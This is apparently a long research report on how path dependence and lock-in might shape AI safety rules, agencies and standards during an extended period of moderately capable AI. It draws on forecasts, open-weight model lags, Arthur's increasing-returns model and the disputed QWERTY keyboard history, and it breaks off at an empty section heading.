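# Path dependence and lock-in during a prolonged era of moderately capable AI

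## The question and the period it concerns

Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, and not only on present costs and preferences. Lock-in is a state that has become hard to leave or unlikely to end, whether or not it is good. Economists used both ideas to study competing technologies, and political scientists later applied them to laws and public bodies.

Wall sockets are an everyday example of lock-in. British sockets take plugs with three rectangular pins, German sockets take plugs with two round ones, and a kettle boils equally well on either. British builders fit British sockets because people own appliances with British plugs, and shops sell those appliances because houses have those sockets. This is an instance of increasing returns, in which an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. The sockets, appliances and electricians' training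 already in place form the installed base. A household that preferred the German design would have to rewire and buy adaptors, and the country could change only if builders, manufacturers and households all switched at about the same time. The difficulty of coordinating that change is part of the switching cost. Being locked in doesn't mean the British plug is bad, since a country can be just as firmly stuck with a good design.

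Suppose AI stays useful and widespread for years or decades without surpassing top experts at nearly everything. In that time people will pass AI safety laws, found agencies and settle into habits. Some of these may outlast the period, and others may disappear when stronger systems arrive. The question is how far research on lock-in, much of it disputed, can help predict which will last.

The question concerns norms, institutions and technical standards. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that persists because others notice and object to breaches. AI developers' practice of publishing a "system card", a document on a new model's abilities and risks, began as a norm. An institution is a lasting organisation or body of rules that gives particular people powers and duties, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. A technical standard is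 a written specification that different makers follow so that their products work together or their measurements agree, such as the Model Context Protocol, which specifies how a model connects to outside tools and data. A norm can fade without anyone deciding to drop it, while closing an agency usually takes a decision, and a widely used standard loses its influence only when many users abandon it.

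### Form and effect

A rule can stay in force after it has stopped having any effect. A rule, body or standard persists in form if it still exists and is nominally in force, and it persists in effect if it still does the job it was set up to do.

Drift occurs when a rule stays the same while the circumstances around it change. For example, a law might regulate any model whose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, exceeds a set threshold. At first the threshold covers every model that worries legislators. Then developers learn to reach the same abilities with a tenth of the compute. Nobody has amended the law and courts would still enforce it, but the worrying models now fall below the threshold.

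A law can have four outcomes. It may last and work, or last without working. Legislators may revise its form to restore its effect. Or they may displace it, repealing it and substituting something else that may do the old job better, worse or not at all. Counting surviving laws is therefore misleading, because it treats a law that lasts without working as a success and a law with a good replacement as a failure.

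System cards show how hard it can be to see the difference from outside. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks, but the 81-page system card for Sol does not mention this. A reader who checked only whether OpenAI had published a card would have missed a fact that bears directly on how fast AI is speeding up its own development, though one omission does not make the card hollow.

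### What "moderately capable" means in December 2026

In this report, moderately capable AI means AI that does much skilled work but does not surpass the best experts at nearly all tasks. The more capable regime is a later period in which AI does surpass them at nearly all tasks. Models that settle famous open problems in mathematics still fit the first definition because their abilities are so uneven, though "moderately" is an odd word for them and does not mean "mediocre".

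The study by Kirgis and colleagues illustrates this unevenness. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credits for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both of their papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

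Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and developers have since released stronger models. But a later and broader evaluation supports the same conclusion. In November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that capabilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models did best where a computer can check the answer and less well where the task called for judgment. METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

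The end of the period may be hard to date even in hindsight. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares the approach of human-level AI to hikers climbing into a cloud. The mist thickens gradually, and none of them can say exactly when they entered it, though later they all agree that they are above it. This is a practical problem for anyone drafting a rule that is meant to change when AI "surpasses experts", because people will disagree about whether it has.

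### Open weights and the spread of capable models

Proliferation is the spread of capable models to many developers and users, so that no single actor can withdraw them. It happens mainly through open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download, run and alter. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu among the companies that publish weights, and its timeline of important releases runs from Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 to Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

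Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, and the gap grows daily until a better open model appears. Earlier flagship releases were roughly two to six months behind at launch.

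Other measures differ somewhat. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of task that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag for hacking and other cyber skills. All these figures may understate the lag behind the true frontier, since companies may have stronger models they have not released.

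A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct it, refuse a customer or switch it off. If the company publishes the model's weights, other people can copy the file and run the model on their own machines without contacting the company. Deleting the original does not affect those copies. Their owners can also train the model further, for instance to stop it refusing dangerous requests. A government can make copies harder to find by banning hosting, but it cannot undo the release.

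Releasing an open model is harder to reverse than adopting a wall socket, which a country could replace if it were willing to pay. People can stop using an old open model, and most will move to a better one, but anyone with suitable hardware will still be able to obtain at least that level of ability. A safety rule that relies on a few companies controlling access therefore has, at current lags, between two and seven months before a given level of ability is available outside their control. The interval would grow if the leading open developers stopped publishing, but governments have not made them stop. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

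### Reasons to expect or plan for a long period

One argument for a long period is that societies absorb new technology slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products, and deciding to adopt them. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can proceed, and they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, as they did with electricity. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities for it.

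Their emphasis has since shifted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to go on improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. They think the speed at which people and organisations can alter how they work holds back change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. But slow diffusion is an argument about AI's effects, and the period in question is defined by AI's abilities. AI systems could surpass experts in the laboratory within a few years, while hospitals and courts still run on older arrangements long after.

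Narayanan has also argued that AI's abilities will not necessarily improve at a runaway pace. He observes that when AI came to write nearly all the code at many companies, those companies shipped software moderately faster and still needed engineers. He expects the same in AI research, with people still doing the work between tasks because nobody can specify that work well enough to hand it over. He grants that the precedent does not guarantee this outcome.

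Governments could also choose to prolong the period. The AI Futures Project, known for its AI 2027 scenario, has published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the discussion under the announcement, one critic objected that limits on giant data centres would fail if researchers found and published a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. Another participant replied that Plan A includes serious attempts to slow such progress. The critic wanted penalties for spreading research findings, and a project member answered that restricting speech would leave the public less able to judge AI's risks. The dispute matters for lock-in because published algorithms, like published weights, are hard to recall.

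On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, arguing that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The first day's signers included chief executives and chief scientists, and Willison gives a later count of 1,324 signers. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

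The letter asks for the means to slow AI development, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define "pacing" as moderating when AI above a specified level of capability is developed in a given jurisdiction. They propose several measures, from a temporary pause to limits on how companies use their computing power. They think the American government could already impose pacing on domestic companies with little preparation, but no source gives good grounds for thinking it will. The letter and the plan make a long period of moderately capable AI plausible, but not likely.

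Ord's reason differs from these because it doesn't require believing that the period will be long. In the Forethought essay he argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates, and that many forecasters hold very wide ranges themselves. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His own median date for it is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He thinks it has only about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years.

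He concludes that governments should hedge against the early arrival of transformative AI, because they would be least prepared for it, and that some people should still take up work that pays off only after many years, such as founding a research field. He also warns against plans that fit today's circumstances too closely. If transformative AI comes in 2035, the leading companies and the balance between America and China may be different, and the public may feel much more strongly about AI. A safety rule built around the present handful of developers might then still be in force but apply to very little.

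### The forecast of a short period

The strongest recent case against a long period comes from the same group that wrote Plan A. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That second milestone roughly marks the start of the more capable regime. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they are consistent with Plan A, which describes what the group wants governments to do in response.

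Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of that size by November.

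They then use several methods to forecast when the superhuman researcher will arrive. Projecting the recent pace without further acceleration gives July or September 2027. Projecting people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The runs of their full model that match METR's estimate give a median of February 2027, and a somewhat later date if the runs must also match a slower pace in May 2026.

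These results are close to one another, but they are not independent, because several start from figures about one company. The central figure is also hard for outsiders to check. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues say that they published quickly, may have made modelling errors and have no firm explanation of why their earlier model was wrong, but they think errors are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

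Much depends on what forecasters call research taste, the judgment to pick good questions and drop bad ones. In the median run of the full model that matches METR's estimate, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested that summer showed no such taste, though they ran on public models and Anthropic may have better ones in-house. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to compare the length of task that models complete with 80% reliability in real work with the length that benchmark trends imply. He finds the implied length 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Some gap is to be expected because real work is messier and harder than a benchmark, but a gap this large is a reason not to read dates directly off the benchmark trend.

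In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position between the camps. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when the crucial events come later. This seems the right way to treat the disagreement. Even by the AI Futures Project's own estimates, the moderately capable period has a 35% to 65% chance of lasting into 2028 or beyond.

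### What remains of the question if the period is short

If the more capable regime begins in 2027 or 2028, some of the question no longer applies. Increasing returns take time to have an effect, and a standard that few people have adopted lacks the installed base that would make it hard to replace. Statistics on how agencies fare over decades would also be of little use in predicting what happens to an agency that is three years old when that regime begins.

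Other parts would matter more. The next period will start with whatever laws, bodies and published weights exist when this one ends, and a short period leaves fewer chances to revise a clumsy first version. If advanced AI can make an arrangement close to permanent, as some writers fear, those first versions would matter even more. And if Kapoor and colleagues are right about bottlenecks, organisations will still be adapting to today's systems when much stronger ones arrive, so the old rules will have to govern both.

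Expectations can also lock in choices early. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, counts path dependence and lock-in among the social mechanisms that could redirect the course of AI, and argues that expecting a breakthrough can disrupt society before the breakthrough comes. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter is a small example, since its signers want governments to build tools now for a speed-up that they cannot yet measure. If governments built and used those tools, the length of the period would depend on rules made during it.

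## Formal models of how a standard locks in

Most later work on lock-in starts from a model that the economist W. Brian Arthur introduced in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published in its best-known version in 1989. Arthur showed that markets can fail to choose the best technology under increasing returns. Economists had generally held that markets do choose the best technology, and according to Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Arthur made that conclusion conditional.

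### Two kinds of adopter in random order

Suppose organisations testing AI systems must each choose one of two formats, A or B, for reporting their results. Half lean towards A and half towards B. They choose one at a time, in an unpredictable order. Each takes the format that is worth more to it when it chooses, and keeps that format permanently.

A format's worth is its stand-alone value, which is what it would be worth with no other users, plus a small bonus for each earlier adopter. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces the numbers from the 1989 article, in which the bonus is 0.1 per earlier adopter.

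| | Worth of A | Worth of B |
|---|---|---|
| A-leaning organisation | 10 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of A | 8 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of B |
| B-leaning organisation | 8 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of A | 10 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of B |

Write *a* for the number of earlier adopters of A and *b* for the number of earlier adopters of B. A B-leaning organisation goes against its own taste and chooses A when

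8 + 0.1*a* > 10 + 0.1*b*, which means *a* − *b* > 20.

By the same reasoning, an A-leaning organisation chooses B once B is more than 20 adopters ahead. This critical lead of 20 is the difference in taste (2) divided by the bonus per adopter (0.1), and it doesn't depend on the total number of adopters. For example, if A has 80 adopters and B has fewer than 60, everyone who arrives from then on chooses A.

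Until either format leads by 21, every organisation follows its own taste, so A's lead goes up or down by one with equal probability at each arrival. This is a random walk. Once A leads by 21, even B-leaning organisations choose A, so its lead keeps growing and B never gets another adopter. The same happens in reverse if B leads by 21. A random walk between two such barriers is certain to hit one of them eventually, so one format will take over.

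Weak increasing returns lock a market in very late. With barriers 21 steps away on either side, the walk lasts 21 × 21 = 441 adopters on average. If the bonus were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the critical lead would be 200 and the average wait about 40,000 adopters.

The outcome also depends partly on preferences. If A-leaning organisations valued A at 12 instead of 10, B would need a lead of more than 40 to win them over, while A would still need only 20 to win over the others. A would then prevail about two times in three. An observer who knew everyone's preferences could calculate those odds but could not name the winner, because that also depends on the order in which organisations arrive. Arthur calls such influences "small events". They may have causes, but they lie outside what the observer knows.

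### Constant and diminishing returns

Without the bonus, adopters always choose by taste. The lead still fluctuates, but its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of adopters. After 10,000 adopters, a typical lead is about 100, so the shares are roughly 50.5% and 49.5%.

Now suppose that each earlier adopter subtracts 0.1. Arthur's example of such diminishing returns is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even organisations that prefer A choose B, and the lead shrinks. The lead can never pass 21, so after 10,000 arrivals each share is within about a tenth of a percentage point of 50%. With constant or diminishing returns, early arrivals have no lasting effect on the shares, which can be predicted from everyone's tastes alone.

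Increasing returns also make the timing of a government subsidy matter. Suppose a government pays each adopter of A a subsidy of 0.5 from the start. A then needs a lead of only 15 to lock in the market, while B needs 25, which raises A's chance of winning from 50% to about 62%. Once A is 200 ahead, the same subsidy for adopters of B changes nobody's choice. Arthur concluded that a government with a clear favourite should support it from the start, but added that it may be hard to know which option to support.

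Growing returns do not always end in lock-in. If the bonus stopped growing after 15 users, it could never exceed 1.5, which is less than the difference in taste, and both formats would survive. Arthur allowed for this case, which matters for standards whose benefits stop growing early. A format may be much more useful with twenty users than with two, but hardly more useful with two hundred.

### Leaving a locked-in standard

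Suppose that A has 200 users and that someone introduces a new format, C, which has none. To an A-leaning organisation choosing for the first time, A is worth 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 30, so C must be worth more than 30 on its own merits. To a B-leaning organisation A is worth 28. In general, an organisation will choose the newcomer only if

stand-alone value of C − stand-alone value of A > 0.1 × (users of A − users of C) + the organisation's own cost of moving.

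The cost of moving is zero for a new arrival. For an existing user it includes new software and retraining.

A large enough jump in stand-alone value meets the condition without any help. If C is worth 31 to everyone, every new arrival takes it. If C is worth 29, only B-leaning organisations take it, and the random contest starts again. Each format then needs a lead of more than 10 among the new arrivals. Delay makes the jump harder, because the value C must exceed rises by 0.1 with each new user of A, reaching 110 when A has 1,000 users.

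By the same arithmetic, a standard can outlast its usefulness. If AI systems changed so much that format A recorded nothing of interest, its stand-alone value might fall from 10 to 0, but 200 fellow users would still make it worth 20. Organisations would go on filling in the reports because everyone else did, even though the reports were no longer useful. Arthur thought something like this was the most common real case. People adopt a technology because it suits current conditions, and by the time those conditions change, users and equipment have adjusted to it. In his model, if just the first 21 organisations lean towards A because it suits today's systems, and every later one leans towards B, B never gets an adopter.

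A converter lowers the stand-alone value C needs to attract users, without improving C itself. Suppose software translates A's reports well enough that a user of C gets 90% of the benefit of A's 200 users. C then starts with a bonus of 18, and an A-leaning organisation will adopt it if its stand-alone value exceeds 12. With a perfect converter the threshold is 10, and organisations choose on merit alone. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) point out in *Coordination and Lock-In*, their survey of the economics of switching costs, that using both products at once has a similar effect, as when many households kept a video recorder when they bought a DVD player.

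However, a converter will be built only if someone wants it. Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington (2009) modelled firms that decide whether to make their products compatible. Firms with installed bases of similar size choose compatibility as long as network effects (the benefits that users get from one another) are not too strong. A firm with a large enough lead may refuse. The smaller firm then cuts its prices to narrow the gap and restore both firms' interest in compatibility.

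Users can also move together. Representing this requires a change to Arthur's model, in which adopters never switch and gain nothing from later adopters. Suppose instead that each organisation benefits from everyone who uses its format now, and can change format at a cost of 1. C has a stand-alone value of 12. An A-leaning organisation that moves alone drops from about 30 to 12 − 1 = 11. If all 200 move at once, it gets 12 + 20 − 1 = 31. All of them would gain from moving together, but the present position is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none can do better by moving alone.

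Many industries settle on standards in committees, where talking helps members coordinate. It helps less when they agree that they need a common format but disagree about which one. Farrell and Klemperer describe how such a committee can turn into a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. Delays can be very long when a standard needs nearly unanimous consent.

One large user may do better than a committee. If a single body controls 100 of the 200 users and moves them all to C, the next A-leaning organisation gets 12 + 10 − 1 = 21 by switching and about 20 by staying, so it follows. A government that ran or paid for half of all testing would be in this position. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner argued in 1985 that if everyone knows everyone else's preferences, even a long line of small users should reach the better standard, because the first can foresee that each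 of the others will follow. Farrell and Klemperer find this fairly convincing for two groups but much less so for many, since the first mover loses heavily if any later user reasons differently.

### Excess inertia and excess momentum

Excess inertia occurs when users stay with an old standard even though moving to a new one would leave them better off after all costs, as with the 200 organisations that would each gain 1 by moving together. The problem is worst when the move has to be gradual, because the first to move bear most of the temporary incompatibility and the last bear almost none. A large installed base does not cause excess inertia by itself, since in principle everyone could move on the same day, but in practice some users have nearly always sunk money or training into the old standard.

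The opposite mistake is excess momentum, in which new arrivals rush to a new standard and strand the users who cannot follow. Suppose C is worth 31 to a new organisation, A is worth 30, and the 200 existing users of A cannot move. The organisation gains 1 by choosing C, but choosing A would have added 0.1 to the position of each existing user, or 20 altogether. The arrivals' benefits to one another are the same whichever format they all choose, so they do not affect the comparison. Newcomers choose C whenever it is worth more than 30, but their gain outweighs the loss to A's users only if C is worth more than 50.

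So whether a standard survives or is replaced is not good evidence of its quality. Firms can also exploit both effects. A temporary price cut can permanently shut out a rival if the market has not yet settled on a standard, and announcing a product early can persuade people to wait for it. Similarly, if a government announces that a better safety standard is coming, organisations may put off adopting the existing one.

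### When lock-in is an error

Arthur used a second example, in which everyone has the same tastes, to show that a market can settle on the worse option. The first ten adopters of A get 10 each, the next ten get 11 each, and so on up by 1. The first ten adopters of B get only 4 each, but the payoff rises by 3 for each further ten. The first arrival chooses A, which makes A still better for the next, and nobody tries B. If 100 people adopt A, their payoffs total 1,450, but they would have totaled 1,750 with B.

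The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, replied that this shows a mistake only if somebody could have known better. They distinguished three degrees of path dependence, which a rule on training compute can illustrate:

- **First degree: the past matters and does no harm.** A legislature has two equally good ways of counting training compute and picks one. Changing it later would be expensive, but nobody has a reason to.
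- **Second degree: the choice looks bad only in hindsight.** The legislature sets a compute threshold, which then drifts because of cheaper training methods that no one had foreseen.
- **Third degree: people could have avoided the inferior outcome with what they knew.** The legislature has good evidence that cheaper methods are coming and a workable alternative in front of it, and it adopts the threshold anyway.

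Only third-degree path dependence involves an error, because in the second degree the legislature did as well as anyone could with the information it had. Likewise, keeping a rule is the best choice available if the cost of changing it, including getting everyone to agree, exceeds the benefit. Liebowitz and Margolis call an inefficiency "remediable" if a feasible arrangement would have removed it, and they argue that there are no convincing cases of remediable lock-in in markets. The keyboard and the video recorder are the most famous candidates, but both histories are in dispute.

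They also think the conditions for third-degree lock-in are very restrictive. Somebody must know that B is better, because otherwise choosing A is not an error. But the adopters must know nothing beyond the payoff to the next person in line, and whoever does know must fail to profit from it. If everyone could see the whole table of payoffs, and each person's payoff depended on the final number of users, everyone could choose B. But everyone choosing A is also an equilibrium. Even with full knowledge of the payoffs, people may expect one another to choose A, and a person who expects that of the other 99 does much worse by choosing B alone.

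Economists disagree about how much this classification achieves. Puffert accepts much of Liebowitz and Margolis's argument about foresight, but points out that historians are usually interested in cases where nobody could foresee the payoffs. A market may lock in before anyone has learned which option is better. The classification also leaves out who wins and who loses, which may be what the parties are fighting about. Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, largely sides with Liebowitz and Margolis and maintains that the debate is fundamentally about whether governments should try to correct what markets have chosen.

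The degrees of path dependence matter less for predicting what will last than for assigning blame. A threshold that nobody could have improved on in 2024 is as hard to replace as one a careless committee chose, if equally many people depend on it. The degrees matter more to someone drafting a rule now. If the main danger is second-degree path dependence, the drafter cannot avoid it by thinking harder and should make the rule easy to revise.

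### Who would pay for a better standard

Liebowitz and Margolis's strongest point is that an owner can pay early adopters to choose the better option. Arthur assumed that nobody owns or promotes either option. Suppose instead that an investor owns B in Arthur's second example. The first ten adopters would each lose 6 by choosing B over A, so the investor pays them 60 in total. The next ten would each lose 3, which costs another 30. The third ten are indifferent, and later adopters prefer B without payment. For slightly more than 90, the investor has moved the market to an option worth 300 more in total, and can recover the money by charging the later adopters.

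The owner of A could also offer subsidies, but B's owner could profitably spend more. Liebowitz and Margolis put the most that each could profitably invest at 1,450 for A and 2,090 for B, though the figure for B seems to include an eleventh group of ten adopters. Without that group, Arthur's table gives 1,750. They illustrate the argument with two towns competing for firms, in which a landowner in the better town subsidises the first arrivals and recovers the cost from later rents. Patents and copyrights can let a technology's owner recover early subsidies in the same way.

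Sponsorship does not always favour the better option, because the owner of the worse one may have more cash or a larger installed base. Farrell and Klemperer find that competition between sponsors works well when the prospect of later success leads them to make generous early offers. When it doesn't, they find that options that appeal to early adopters have the advantage over ones that would serve later adopters better.

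In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, the economic historian Paul David (1999) argued that it is circular to infer, from the absence of a firm that profits by introducing a better arrangement, that there was nothing to gain. The inference assumes that markets correct their failures in order to show that there were none. He pointed out that a better arrangement could make everyone richer without any one firm being able to profit by introducing it. He also asked why only those who suspect a loss should bear the burden of proof. His objections are a fair reply to a general presumption in favour of markets, but they do not show that any particular standard is inferior.

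His distinction between private profit and collective gain matters most when nobody can own the standard, as is often the case with safety rules. An organisation that spent 90 on getting a better reporting format started could not charge later users, who could copy it freely. Many of the people who benefit never adopt the format. They are members of the public whom a dangerous model might have harmed, and they are too numerous and too unsure of their own stake to pay for it together. Even if developers coordinated perfectly, they might settle on a weak format, because the table would include only their own payoffs. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims of inferior lock-in in private markets, but added that "in nonmarket contexts less is known."

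Some safety standards have sponsors. A firm that sells testing services has a reason to promote good tests, or at least tests it can run, and an insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to want them prevented. A government can also act as the sponsor by subsidising early adopters or by making the better standard compulsory, which solves the coordination problem. But the officials responsible do not receive the gain of 300 themselves, and political scientists have separate theories of when officials revise a rule. Arthur considered giving pioneers a limited right to compensation from later users, but saw a difficulty. If the right covers only one narrow version, latecomers can easily get round it, and if it covers a whole approach, it keeps others from exploring that approach.

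## Disputed histories of technical lock-in

Arthur showed in theory that a market can settle on the worse of two standards. Economists have argued for forty years about whether any real market has done so, mostly using the typewriter keyboard layout as their example. They tend to conflate three claims about a standard: that it persisted, that it won by chance, and that it was inferior to an available alternative. Each claim needs different evidence. Sales figures can show that a standard persisted. Finding out whether it won by chance requires a close study of the few years in which it won. Showing that it was inferior requires a fair comparison with the alternative, which is hard to arrange once nearly everybody has learned to use the winner.

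### David's account of the QWERTY keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of lock-in among economists. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, spent six years perfecting a typewriter whose keys were at first in alphabetical order. Each key swung a metal typebar up to print a letter, and typebars struck in quick succession tended to clash and jam. Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took on the design in 1873 and at first sold few machines. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and rival makers were introducing machines without typebars. Some of these used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held the letters DHIATENSOR, enough to spell more than 70% of English words. Between 1895 and 1905, however, the main makers of machines without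 typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

David traces the change to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was developed on Remington's layout. He names three causes of the lock-in that followed. The first is technical interrelatedness, meaning that an office's typists and machines had to match. This led to the second, economies of scale, a form of increasing returns, because more typists learned QWERTY as more offices bought QWERTY machines, and vice versa. The third is the "quasi-irreversibility" of investment. Typists could not easily unlearn their skill, but manufacturers could change keyboards cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

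A letter from before touch typing supports him on this last point. In November 1872 James Densmore, Sholes's financial backer, was trying out a rearranged keyboard and wrote that he was beginning to get "quite familiar" with it by the end of the second letter he typed on it. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, found the letter in a Milwaukee museum. A hunt-and-peck typist could change layouts in an afternoon or so, while later experiments found that trained touch typists needed about a hundred hours.

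David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". As a better alternative, he pointed to the keyboard that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented with W. L. Dealey in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that the cost of retraining a group of typists on Dvorak's layout would be recovered within their first ten days back at full-time work.

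### The typing studies

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) challenged that evidence in *The Fable of the Keys*. Six years later, in the *Reason* article *Typing Errors*, they described their search for the navy study. Several scholars had mentioned it, but the Navy Library, the Library of Congress and the National Archives could not produce a copy. Liebowitz and Margolis finally found one at Dvorak International, an organisation based in Vermont.

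The navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards for two hours a day. Their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists received extra training on QWERTY. They started at 29 words a minute and improved by 28%. The report concluded that skill grew eleven times as fast on the Dvorak keyboard.

Liebowitz and Margolis found several faults in this comparison. The report doesn't explain how the navy picked either group. The Dvorak typists had well above average dexterity and near-average IQs but typed very slowly, so they might have improved quickly on any keyboard, and the report gives no such scores for the QWERTY group. The two groups' speeds were also calculated differently. For Dvorak, the report compares the first test with the last, but for QWERTY it compares the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which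 counts some of the early improvement as part of the starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Without it, the gain would be somewhat over 50%, much closer to the Dvorak group's 75%. The foreword also mentions two earlier trials that the writers had set aside as unfair.

Dvorak had a stake in the result. He held the keyboard's patent, and the Carnegie Commission for Education had earlier given him $130,000 or more to study keyboards. He was also the navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies during the war, and two later writers on typing, Earle Strong and Foulke, report that he conducted the 1944 experiment himself. This doesn't prove the figures false, but a study with such a weak comparison needed a disinterested author. The navy was persuaded at the time. Galbraith and Kay report that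 it ordered several thousand Dvorak typewriters but that the Treasury blocked the order.

In 1956 the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the federal government, tested whether the government should switch from QWERTY to Dvorak keyboards. Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, ran the experiment. Ten government typists first retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day, and took well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speeds. They then continued training while ten QWERTY typists of matched skill began a parallel course on their own keyboard. The Dvorak group improved more slowly from then on and was less accurate in one-minute and five-minute tests. Strong advised the government against adopting Dvorak, and according to the Library of Congress (2023), it decided within months to stay with QWERTY.

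Liebowitz and Margolis call Strong's experiment carefully controlled, as do Galbraith and Kay, but all four defend QWERTY. With ten people in a group, a few slow learners could also have changed the result. Two smaller studies found similar retraining times. In a 1973 study, six typists at Western Electric were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training than they had been on QWERTY. In a 1978 study at Oregon State University, typists regained up to 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours. Neither study gave a comparison group extra practice on QWERTY.

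These experiments tested whether experienced typists should switch. They showed that switching was expensive, which is good evidence against the navy's ten-day figure. They are much weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should learn, and David's charge that the industry chose the wrong system depends on beginners, since most typists in the 1890s were new to the skill. The evidence on beginners is poor. Time reported that children at the University of Chicago's elementary school learned twice as fast on Dvorak keyboards. But when Dvorak and his co-authors published results of this kind in 1936, they compared seventh and eighth graders at that school with students in ordinary high schools, who took different tests in classes of different lengths.

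Ergonomists have tried to compare QWERTY and Dvorak without retraining anyone. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, notes that three of the studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite found Dvorak ahead by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. Liebowitz and Margolis read these figures as showing no clear advantage. Kay replied that even a few percent should matter in a competitive market, unless something prevents people from switching. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts QWERTY's disadvantage at about 10%. Anson, Simpson and colleagues explain that a direct test is now nearly impossible because any adult volunteer has hundreds or thousands of hours of practice on QWERTY and at most a few on the alternative.

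### The rebuttal and David's replies

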